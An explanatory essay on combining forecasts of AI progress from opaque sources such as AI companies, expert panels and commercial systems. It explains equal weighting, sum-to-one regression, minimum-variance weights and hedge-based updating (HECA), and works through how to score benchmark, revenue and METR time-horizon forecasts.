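# Combining opaque forecasts of AI progress with constrained weights and hedge updating

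## The problem of combining forecasts whose makers' models are hidden

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Economists have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly for figures such as growth and inflation. Many of their methods need only the numbers a forecaster has issued, so they might work for forecasts of AI progress, which often come from people and companies who do not reveal how they reached them.

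Suppose a ministry needs to put one figure in its plan for how capable AI systems will be at the end of next year. It chooses the percentage of questions on a difficult exam that the best publicly available model will answer correctly. It receives four forecasts: 82 percent from one AI company, 78 from a second, 64 from a panel of outside experts, and 72 from a commercial forecasting system. The companies rely on internal test results that they will not share, the panel reports one number without its members' reasoning, and the forecasting system's vendor treats its software as a trade secret. All four are opaque forecasters, meaning that they issue forecasts but do not reveal the model or reasoning behind them.

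### The terms, in the ministry's numbers

A *forecast* is a number issued before the outcome is known, such as the first company's 82. The *outcome* is the number the ministry later observes. The error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the best model scores 70, the first company's error is −12 and its *squared error* is (−12)² = 144. The *loss* is the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known, and squared error is the usual choice. It penalizes large misses more than proportionally. The first company missed by twice as much as the expert panel, so its loss is four times as large.

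| Forecaster | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI company | 82 | −12 | 144 |
| Second AI company | 78 | −8 | 64 |
| Expert panel | 64 | 6 | 36 |
| Commercial system | 72 | −2 | 4 |
| Equal-weight average of the four | 74 | −4 | 16 |

A *combination weight* is the number by which the ministry multiplies a forecaster's forecast before adding the forecasts together. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in the order of the table, the combined forecast is 8.2 + 15.6 + 19.2 + 28.8 = 71.8. These weights satisfy the *total-weight constraint*, which requires them to sum to one. Without this constraint, the combined forecast could differ from a forecast that all the forecasters agreed on. For example, if all four said 70 and the weights summed to 0.9, the combined forecast would be 63.

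Weights that are non-negative and sum to one belong to the *simplex*. They make the combination an average, which always lies within the range of the individual forecasts. Weights of 1.5 on the first company, −0.5 on the panel and zero on the other two also sum to one, but they lie outside the simplex and yield 91, above all four forecasts. Lee's *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors* explains that when two forecasters' errors move closely together, the combination with the smallest expected squared error can put a negative weight on the worse forecaster and a weight above one on the better. To use such weights, however, the ministry would need to know the correlation accurately, and it would have to estimate it from a few past errors.

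The *equal-weight average* requires no estimation. Each forecaster gets a weight of 0.25, the combination is 74, and the squared error is 16. Only the commercial system did better, and the ministry could not have known beforehand that it would. The four separate losses average 62, which is the loss the ministry could have expected from picking a forecaster at random. Part of the improvement is guaranteed, because an average of forecasts never has a larger squared error than the average of the forecasters' own squared errors. The rest of the improvement depends on whether errors fall on both sides of the outcome, as they did here because the panel guessed too low.

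Equal weighting is the benchmark for other weighting schemes, and few beat it easily. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and reports wide agreement on this. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. Lee cautions that in a very large pool each weight becomes tiny, so one excellent forecaster has little effect among many bad ones. This is less of a concern with four forecasters.

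A *round* is one cycle in which the ministry receives the forecasts, issues its combination, and later observes the outcome. Forecasting once a year gives five rounds in five years.

The last term, *regret*, is defined using a *committee*, a chosen subset of forecasters whose forecasts the ministry merges into one. For example, the panel and the commercial system form a committee whose average forecast is 68. Regret is the combined forecast's average loss minus the average loss of the best single committee in hindsight. Suppose one committee has losses of 4, 25 and 16 over three rounds, an average of 15, while a second has 36, 9 and 36, an average of 27. Both err in the same direction every time, and the ministry splits its weight evenly between them. The ministry's losses are then 16, 16 and 25, an average of 19, so its regret is 19 − 15 = 4. Regret is measured against keeping one committee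 throughout, rather than switching to the better one each round, which would have given an average loss of under 10.

### What opacity takes away and what it leaves

If the models were open, the ministry could do much more than average the forecasts. It could check whether a company's forecast assumes that spending on computing power keeps rising at its present rate, look for mistakes in the data, or rerun the code with a different assumption to see how much the forecast changes. It could also pool everyone's data and build a single model of its own. It can't do any of this when the models are hidden. Lee describes the same problem in economics, where a user of professional forecasters' predictions often has only the individual forecasts.

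When forecasters' models are hidden, the ministry can judge them only by comparing their past forecasts with the outcomes. *Elements of Forecasting*, a standard textbook by Diebold, starts from the same record in its treatment of evaluating and combining forecasts. The record is enough to compute a forecaster's mean error, which measures bias, and the variance of its errors, which measures scatter. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. A company that overshoots by exactly 5 points every year has a mean squared error of 25, all of it from bias, and the ministry can remove it by subtracting 5 from the next forecast. A panel that is 5 points too high one year and 5 too low the next also has a mean squared error of 25, but all of it comes from variance, which a constant correction can't reduce.

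Diebold's worked example shows how much a forecaster's record can reveal when its reasoning is hidden. OverSea Services, a cargo shipper, forecast its weekly volume from North America to Europe in two ways: with a quantitative model, and by asking its sales representatives for their opinion. Over 499 weeks, the representatives' forecasts were too low by 1.02 units on average, while the model's mean error was close to zero. The model also had the lower root mean squared error (which is in the same units as the forecasts), at 1.26 against 1.48 for the representatives. Diebold then corrected both sets of forecasts by regression, which didn't require knowing how the representatives arrived at their numbers. After correction, the representatives had the lower error, at 0.74 against 0.85 for the model, and combining the two reduced it to 0.70. These last figures make the method look somewhat better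 than it is, because Diebold measured them on the same weeks that he used to fit the corrections.

The ministry may have only five rounds to judge by, not 499, and luck is hard to tell from skill in such a short record. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which a survey of forecasters predicts US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts derived from inflation-indexed bonds have an error of 1.92. One of the two had to have the lower error even if they are equally good in the long run, so the survey's lower figure alone does not establish that it is the better source. A ministry that shifted all its weight to last year's most accurate forecaster would be making this mistake on much thinner evidence.

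### Assuming nothing about forecasters or outcomes

The same paper supplies the standard example of an opaque forecaster. Diebold was defending a test for comparing forecasts that he and Roberto Mariano had published in 1995. He stressed that the test works directly on forecast errors, and argued that it must because in many important applications the user does not know the models, as when a third party supplies forecasts from proprietary ones. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (Su, 2021) adapts the example to a decision maker who buys forecasts from a vendor that keeps its models secret. The ministry's subscription is such a purchase. Diebold's paper also covers forecasts with no formal model behind them, such as surveys, prediction markets and expert judgment, so it applies to the panel too.

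Diebold's test makes one assumption, that the gap between two forecasters' losses is stable over time, with a constant average and spread. He considers this a reasonable approximation in many cases and notes that users can check it against the record. The assumption seems strong for AI forecasts, because a single year of unexpectedly fast progress could favor one forecaster over another with no sign of this in earlier rounds. Five rounds are also too few for a meaningful check.

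Su drops even this assumption and treats whatever produces the forecasts and outcomes as a black box. Su's mathematical guarantee holds whether the outcomes follow a trend, break from it suddenly or switch between regimes. It holds even if an adversary picks each outcome to make the decision maker's loss as large as possible. Su avoids stronger assumptions for the sake of credibility, following the economist Charles Manski, who argued that they allow more powerful conclusions but make those conclusions less believable.

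If outcomes can be anything, no method can guarantee a small error. Su instead guarantees low regret, meaning that if losses stay within some bound, the combination's average loss will in the long run be about as low as that of the best committee, or lower. If every committee overshoots the exam score by 20 points every year, a combination that also overshoots by 20 has zero regret, but the ministry's plan is still badly wrong. Su also sets aside the possibility that forecasters shade their numbers for strategic reasons. This omission matters more for AI companies forecasting their own industry than for economists answering a central bank's questionnaire.

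The method moves weight toward committees that have recently done well, which, as Su says, makes sense if good performance tends to persist. The regret guarantee holds either way, but a worthwhile gain over the equal-weight average probably requires good performance to persist at least for a while.

### From airline passengers to HECA

Wang and colleagues trace combining forecasts back at least to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), in which Bates and Granger used past errors to combine two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Granger (2001) later explained that they made the two weights add to one because they assumed each forecast was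 unbiased, that is, right on average, and wanted the combination to be unbiased too. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan treated the choice of weights as a regression of outcomes on forecasts. The hedge algorithm came from computer science, where Freund and Schapire published it in 1997. It multiplies each weight by a factor that gets smaller as the latest loss gets larger, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Economists repeatedly found that equal weights beat their more elaborate schemes, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. Guided by this puzzle, Diebold and Shin proposed a regression in 2019 that pulls the weights toward equality. Su combined this regression with the hedge algorithm in 2021 to create the *hedge egalitarian committees algorithm*, or HECA.

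HECA works in two stages. In the first, the decision maker forms one committee of every possible size. For the ministry, that means four committees: the best single forecaster, a pair, a trio and the full set. The decision maker uses the past record to choose each committee's members and applies a penalty to keep their weights close to equal. The members never meet, and the same forecaster can sit on several committees. Each committee produces one forecast.

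The second stage combines the committees' forecasts. The ministry would start by giving each committee an equal weight of 0.25. After an outcome is known, the hedge algorithm cuts the weights of committees with larger losses more, then rescales all the weights, so the next combined forecast leans toward the committees that have done better. The forecasters only need to keep issuing numbers.

HECA's arithmetic is not specific to economics and could also be applied to exam scores. But Su built it for economic forecasts and tested it only on predictions of euro-area growth from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

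## Collecting AI forecasts that can be scored

HECA needs a table of past forecasts and outcomes, with one row per round. For euro-area growth, Su could take the forecasts from a central bank's quarterly survey and the outcomes from the EU's statistics agency. AI forecasts come from sources that ask different questions on different schedules, so the ministry would have to build the table itself.

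### Who forecasts AI progress, and in what form

Some AI forecasts predict a number on a given date, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) on December 31. The ministry can score these directly with squared error. Others give the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. The ministry can score those by recording the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 60 percent for an event that happens has a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Arrival-date forecasts, which name the year when AI will reach some milestone, need separate treatment because they have no outcome until the milestone is reached.

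Company leaders mostly offer arrival dates and broad claims. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI has no agreed definition, so people could dispute whether it had arrived. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent predictions and had settled 5 of its 11 entries by September. One was a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site grades such claims as hits or misses, so somebody has to decide what counts as joining the workforce. Companies sometimes give figures, as when OpenAI projected in September 2024 that its 2025 revenue would be $11.6 billion, but too few to form a track record.

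Companies may also hold more careful forecasts that outsiders can't see. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full document, but the public gets at most a summary, so the ministry could not score these forecasts as the AI Office could. Even the AI Office would struggle to average them, because companies may define their tiers differently.

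Expert panels are easier to use. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It aims to run one survey, or wave, every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, in which panelists forecast the longest *time horizon* of any AI model by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours at an 80 percent success rate. But LEAP's topics change from wave to wave, and the panel did not repeat a question until Wave 8. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast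 Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave after it.

A yearly survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, comes closest to what the ministry needs. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. It asked them to forecast scores on five benchmarks, the combined revenue of three AI companies and the level of public concern, and to give the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, according to a review of the results by the research group Epoch AI, so they do not represent AI experts in general.

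The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts when milestones will arrive, such as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan for quarterly revisions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the next one, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. The group publishes its model, so it isn't an opaque forecaster, but the ministry can score its numbers like everyone else's. The *AI 2027* scenario also contained dated figures, such as a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

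Automated systems are the newest source. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as startups that build them. The ministry could put its own question to such a system, in its own words, as often as it liked. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduces AIRO, a public dashboard on which several language models estimate the probability of catastrophes. AIRO produces many forecasts, but catastrophes are so rare that the ministry would have almost nothing to score them against.

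### Choosing a target

A good target has a fixed date, a named data source and frequent outcomes. Its wording also has to specify which results count. Binksmith and his co-authors accepted only scores from a single attempt at each SWE-bench problem, because a software engineer normally can't submit five answers and keep the best. This excluded the 71.7 percent OpenAI reported for o3, which came from five attempts. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they specified the 40 tasks in the version published in August 2024.

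LEAP's question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, doesn't use a fixed set of tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14 percent on the hard problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. But the problems change over time, so a better model could get a lower score on a later set.

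The data source also has to keep reporting until the question resolves. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework for rating its models' risks and dropped persuasion from the list, which left one of AI Digest's questions without an answer. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to go unanswered too, but Epoch AI later recorded the outcome as yes. Independent testers can also leave gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them. The 2025 result for RE-Bench covered only five of its seven machine-learning research problems, and it came from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested some newer models.

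The ministry could ask, "What is the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR will have published by the last day of the quarter?" That would give four outcomes a year, though the ministry would need to specify the version of METR's test.

### Choosing a scale

Which forecaster looks better can depend on whether errors are measured in dollars or as ratios. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Suppose another forecaster had said $50 billion. The survey median would be closer in dollars, missing by $14.4 billion rather than $19.6 billion, but the other forecast would be closer as a ratio, missing by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 1.9.

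| | Survey median | Hypothetical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, in billions of dollars | 16 | 50 |
| Error in billions | 14.4 | −19.6 |
| Squared error | 207 | 384 |
| Error in natural logarithms | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| Squared error in logarithms | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The survey had the smaller error in dollars, but the hypothetical forecast had the smaller error in logarithms, since the survey was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the hypothetical forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.6. The ranking reverses in this way for any hypothetical forecast between $44.8 billion and $57.8 billion.

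The logarithm of revenue is a better choice than raw dollars because revenue grows by multiplication. Epoch AI found that many respondents reasoned this way, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year. Raw dollars would also give recent years too much influence. The three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so a 10 percent miss then would have meant a squared error of 0.41. A 10 percent miss a year later would have meant 9.24, about 23 times as much, so the latest round would nearly determine the weights. Time horizons have the same problem because they have grown exponentially.

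The ministry should combine forecasts on the same scale that it uses to score them. The simple average of $16 billion and $50 billion is $33 billion, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives $28.3 billion. On the log scale, the weights also need to sum to one so that the ministry gets the same combined time horizon whether the forecasters answer in minutes or hours.

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long because they stop at 100 percent. The ministry can use *log-odds* for these scores, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. Suppose one forecaster says 55 percent and the outcome is 50, while another says 97 and the outcome is 92. Both are off by 5 percentage points, but in log-odds the first error is 0.20 and the second is 1.03, because the second forecaster expected the model to fail on 3 percent of the problems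 and it failed on 8 percent. Combining forecasts in log-odds also keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent, even with negative weights.

Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so the ministry can't use them to score yes-or-no events and should leave those probabilities as they are. They also treat 100 percent as the highest possible score, but mistakes in the test problems can put the real ceiling lower. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified's problems are flawed. RE-Bench scores run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for an expert's solution, and models can score higher than 1, where log-odds are undefined.

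The logarithm of task length doesn't track difficulty perfectly either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, so the problem mainly affects rounds held when horizons were still measured in minutes.

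### Outcomes that change after scoring

OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first reported a best 2025 score of 66.3 percent, then revised it to 72.6 percent after publishing its review. The survey's median forecast had been 60 percent, so the revision doubled the median's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points and quadrupled its squared error. A forecaster who had said 75 percent would have done worse than the median on the first figure and better on the second.

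METR has changed its measurements several times. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. METR recalculated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models, partly because some were no longer available, so a ministry with older rounds can't convert all of them to the new version. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on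 Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even without revisions, the outcomes are uncertain. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wider than the range she was forecasting. When the outcome is this uncertain, a single round is weak evidence of which of two reasonable forecasts was closer.

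Growth in the time horizon may be a better forecasting target than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human working times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The ministry could therefore ask how many times longer the horizon will be at the end of the year than at the start, and measure both with the same version. A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would then cancel out.

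Official growth figures are often revised after publication, so Su scored every forecast against the "flash" estimate, which appears about 45 days after the quarter ends. The ministry could likewise use whatever figure its named source shows on February 14 and not change the scores after that. For AI, this rule slightly favors low forecasts, because test results that arrive later can raise a "best score so far" but only a correction can lower it. The ministry could record the revised outcomes in a second column and check whether using them would have changed the weights much.

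### News that arrives during a survey

AI Digest's survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. In December, OpenAI announced o3, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 percent to about 24 percent. That was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. A comparison of the two groups would partly reflect differences between people who answered early and people who answered late.

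LEAP had a milder version of this problem. Its eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and closed on May 11. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have known it. The ministry should record the date of each forecast and compare only forecasts made with the same news available. It could also let everyone revise until a common deadline and score only the final answers.

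The information a survey gives respondents can also be out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent because the researchers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. An error like this may push all the forecasts in the same direction, and then no set of weights that sum to one can fully remove it.

### Forecasters who skip rounds

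Few forecasters answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, but only 264 people from the two groups completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. If the ministry treats the panel's median as one forecaster, the median can change just because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it compared Waves 1 and 8 by including only people who had completed both.

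Su had the same problem with the central bank's survey. Su excluded any expert who missed two quarters in a row, which left 21 experts over 35 quarters, and filled each remaining gap with the average of the other experts' forecasts for that quarter. A ministry working in real time couldn't exclude experts in quite the same way, because it wouldn't know at the start who would drop out later.

Filling a gap with the average of the other forecasts leaves the equal-weight average unchanged, but it can badly distort the absent forecaster's record. In the ministry's example, where the outcome was 70, the first company's loss was 144. If the company had not answered, the ministry would have entered the mean of 78, 64 and 72, which is 71.3, and the company's loss would have been 1.8. A forecaster can therefore improve its record by skipping the rounds it expects to get wrong. Skipping this round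 would have worsened the commercial system's record. Its loss was only 4, but the mean of the other three forecasts is 74.7, which would have given it a loss of 21.8.

Filling one gap hardly matters in a record of 35 quarters, but in a record of five yearly rounds the filled value is a fifth of the data. The ministry could instead leave the gap empty and rescale the weights of the forecasters who answered so that the weights sum to one. It could judge a forecaster that misses some rounds by comparing that forecaster's loss with the average loss of the others in the rounds the forecaster answered, which corrects for some rounds being harder than others. A forecaster could still choose to answer only in rounds where it expects an advantage.

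### How many rounds exist today

In early December 2026 the record is very short. The counts below cover the forecasts described above.

| Source | Schedule | Scored rounds on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Irregular | No regular series; a few settled claims |
| Companies' estimates under the EU code | Part of their safety documents | None that outsiders can score |
| LEAP | Roughly monthly, with changing questions | None yet for the end-of-2026 benchmark questions |
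| AI Digest survey | Yearly | One, for 2025; the second ends on December 31 |
| AI Futures Project | Several updates a year | One graded set of figures, for 2025; no arrival date settled |
| Automated systems | On demand or by season | Six seasons against professionals, on general questions |

The automated systems have the longest record, from tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists six seasons since 2024 in which a team of forecasting bots competed with professional forecasters. But the questions covered many topics, and a bot that forecasts elections well won't necessarily forecast benchmark scores well.

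Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report the AI Futures Project's graded figures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, then raised the estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in, so even this one round of grading took months to settle.

The year isn't over, but GPT-5.2 has already scored 33 percent, so the LEAP experts' median forecast of 14 percent was too low. The best score so far can only rise, so a forecast of it can be proven too low before the deadline but not too high. If the ministry scored questions as soon as their answers seemed clear, it would score the underestimates first and wrongly conclude that the cautious forecasters were worse than they are.

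AI Digest's survey covers five benchmarks but provides fewer than five independent rounds, because all five resolved on the same day and the same models drove progress on them. Epoch AI notes that performance on the benchmarks is quite correlated, perhaps because it reflects one underlying level of capability. A year of surprisingly fast progress would therefore favor the optimists on most of the questions at once.

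By a standard formula, the average of *n* equally variable errors, with correlation ρ between every pair, is as uncertain as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the errors on five benchmarks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent errors, and those on fifty benchmarks to only about 2.0. The 0.5 is just an illustration, since the true correlation of the forecasters' errors is unknown, but adding more questions with the same deadline has limited value.

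The ministry also cannot learn between questions that resolve together, because the hedge algorithm needs an outcome before the next forecast and all the forecasts are in before the first outcome arrives. The ministry should put the five errors on comparable scales, average each forecaster's five losses, and count that average as one round.

Quarterly questions would help if each forecast covered only the next quarter. If the ministry collected year-ahead forecasts every quarter, each would share nine of its twelve months with the next, and one surprise could affect four outcomes in a row. Even with four non-overlapping rounds a year, the ministry would need almost nine years to match the 35 quarters in Su's data.

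## Estimating weights that sum to one

Once the ministry has a table of past forecasts and outcomes, it can estimate combination weights by regression. It finds the weights that would have brought the combined forecast closest to the past outcomes, then applies them to the next round. Because the record for AI is short, the estimates can be so poor that equal weights would have done better.

### Three regressions

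Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, compared three regressions of outcomes on forecasts. Each minimizes the sum of squared errors over the past rounds. The sum-to-one regression has no constant and requires the weights to sum to one. The free-weight regression also has no constant, but its weights can have any sum. The regression with a constant also leaves the weights free, and it adds the same number to every combined forecast.

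The difference is clearest when all the forecasters make the same mistake. Suppose they always agree and are always 6 points too high. Then only the sum of the weights affects the combined forecast, and the three regressions fit the past data as follows.

| Outcome | Every forecaster's forecast | Sum-to-one weights | Free weights | Free weights and a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 | 36 | 33.1 | 30 |
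| 60 | 66 | 66 | 60.7 | 60 |
| 90 | 96 | 96 | 88.3 | 90 |

The common forecast is always 6 points too high, and weights that sum to one can't correct this because they return the same forecast. Unconstrained weights that total 0.92 do better, but they take more points off a high forecast than off a low one. Adding a constant of −6 removes the error exactly.

This is why Granger and Ramanathan preferred the regression with a constant when forecasts are biased. In their test on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, it beat the usual sum-to-one weights on both the data used for fitting and later data. It could not have done worse on the fitting data, because it allows every combination that the sum-to-one regression allows. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, show that the regression with a constant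 always fits past data at least as well as the free-weight regression, which always fits at least as well as the sum-to-one regression. Only the result on later data is evidence of better forecasting, and it comes from one commodity.

A close fit to a short record means very little. With four forecasters, the regression with a constant estimates five numbers, so if the ministry has five rounds, the regression can normally match all five outcomes perfectly, even if the forecasters were guessing at random. The sum-to-one regression estimates only three numbers, because the fourth weight is one minus the sum of the others.

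The ministry could also keep the weights summing to one and add a constant, as Elliott (2011) does in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. The constant removes the combination's average error, so the weights only need to reduce the scatter of its errors. A simpler option is to add a constant to the equal-weight average, which requires estimating one number. That could correct AI forecasts that are usually too low, as long as the bias persists.

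### What the total-weight constraint guarantees

The usual argument for the constraint is that it preserves unbiasedness. If the weights w₁, …, wₙ sum to one, the outcome y equals w₁y + … + wₙy, so the combined error is a weighted sum of the forecasters' errors:

y − (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) = w₁(y − f₁) + … + wₙ(y − fₙ)

If every forecast is unbiased, every error on the right is zero on average, so the combined error is too.

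The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give this proof for two forecasters. It also works for negative weights, but it assumes that the weights are fixed rather than estimated and that every forecaster is unbiased, which AI companies may not be.

In 1988 Diebold gave another reason to make the weights sum to one. If they don't, the combined error includes an extra term, which is the outcome multiplied by one minus the total weight. For example, if the weights sum to 0.9 and the exam scores in three successive years are 50, 60 and 70, the extra term is 5, 6 and 7 points. The combined errors will then tend to rise with the scores, even if the forecasters' own errors are unrelated from year to year. Errors that are related over time are *serially correlated*, and the ministry could have used last year's error to improve this year's forecast. Adding a constant of 6 to the combined forecast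 would change the extra term to −1, 0 and 1, which still rises. Weights that sum to one remove the term. This matters for AI because benchmark scores and time horizons have mostly moved in one direction.

The constraint can't remove serial correlation in the forecasters' errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* starts from Bates and Granger's original example and finds that the errors of combined forecasts can be strongly correlated over time. It corrects for this by adding a fraction of the last combined error to the next combined forecast. If the last forecast was 8 points too low and the fraction is one half, the ministry would add 4 points to the next one. The gain from this correction was often larger than the original gain from combining. But the ministry would have to estimate the fraction as well as the weights from a handful of rounds.

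### The minimum-variance weights

Bates and Granger didn't use regression. They looked for the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of two forecasters' errors, and let K be their covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

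w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)K

and it is smallest when

w = (V₂ − K) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2K).

The sum-to-one regression also leads to Bates and Granger's formula. It starts from y = wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂ + error. Subtracting f₂ from both sides gives y − f₂ = w(f₁ − f₂) + error, where y − f₂ is the second forecaster's error, e₂, and f₁ − f₂ equals e₂ − e₁. Least squares sets w to the average of e₂(e₂ − e₁) divided by the average of (e₂ − e₁)². Expanding these products gives the formula, with averages from the record in place of the true variances and covariance. The match depends on the errors averaging zero, since otherwise their average squares include bias as well as variance.

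Wang and colleagues give the general version for more than two forecasters. The ministry would put all the variances and covariances in a matrix, invert it, add up each row of the inverse, and rescale the totals to sum to one. Four forecasters have 4 variances and 6 covariances. Su's data has 231 variances and covariances for 21 experts, but only 35 quarters of forecasts.

Suppose the expert panel and one AI company both give unbiased forecasts of the exam score. The standard deviation of the errors is 10 points for the panel and 12 for the company. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 10 × 12 = 60, and the panel's weight is (144 − 60) / (100 + 144 − 120) = 0.68. The company gets the remaining 0.32. The combined error has a standard deviation of 9.3 points, which is below the panel's 10 but only slightly below the 9.5 from equal weights.

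| Correlation of errors | Weight on the panel | Weight on the company | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | −0.88 | 9.4 | 10.9 |

The best weights gain so little at low correlations because the two forecasters are almost equally accurate. With two forecasters, equal weights are optimal whenever the variances are equal, whatever the correlation. Elliott shows that for larger pools, equal weights are optimal whenever every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum.

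### Why a weight can be negative

At a correlation of 0.9, the company's errors are mostly larger versions of the panel's. When the panel is 10 points too high, the company is on average 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points too high. So if the panel forecasts 80 and the company forecasts 84, the company's higher number is a sign that both are too high. To get the best combination, the ministry starts from the panel's forecast and moves away from the company's by 29 percent of the gap between them, which gives about 79.

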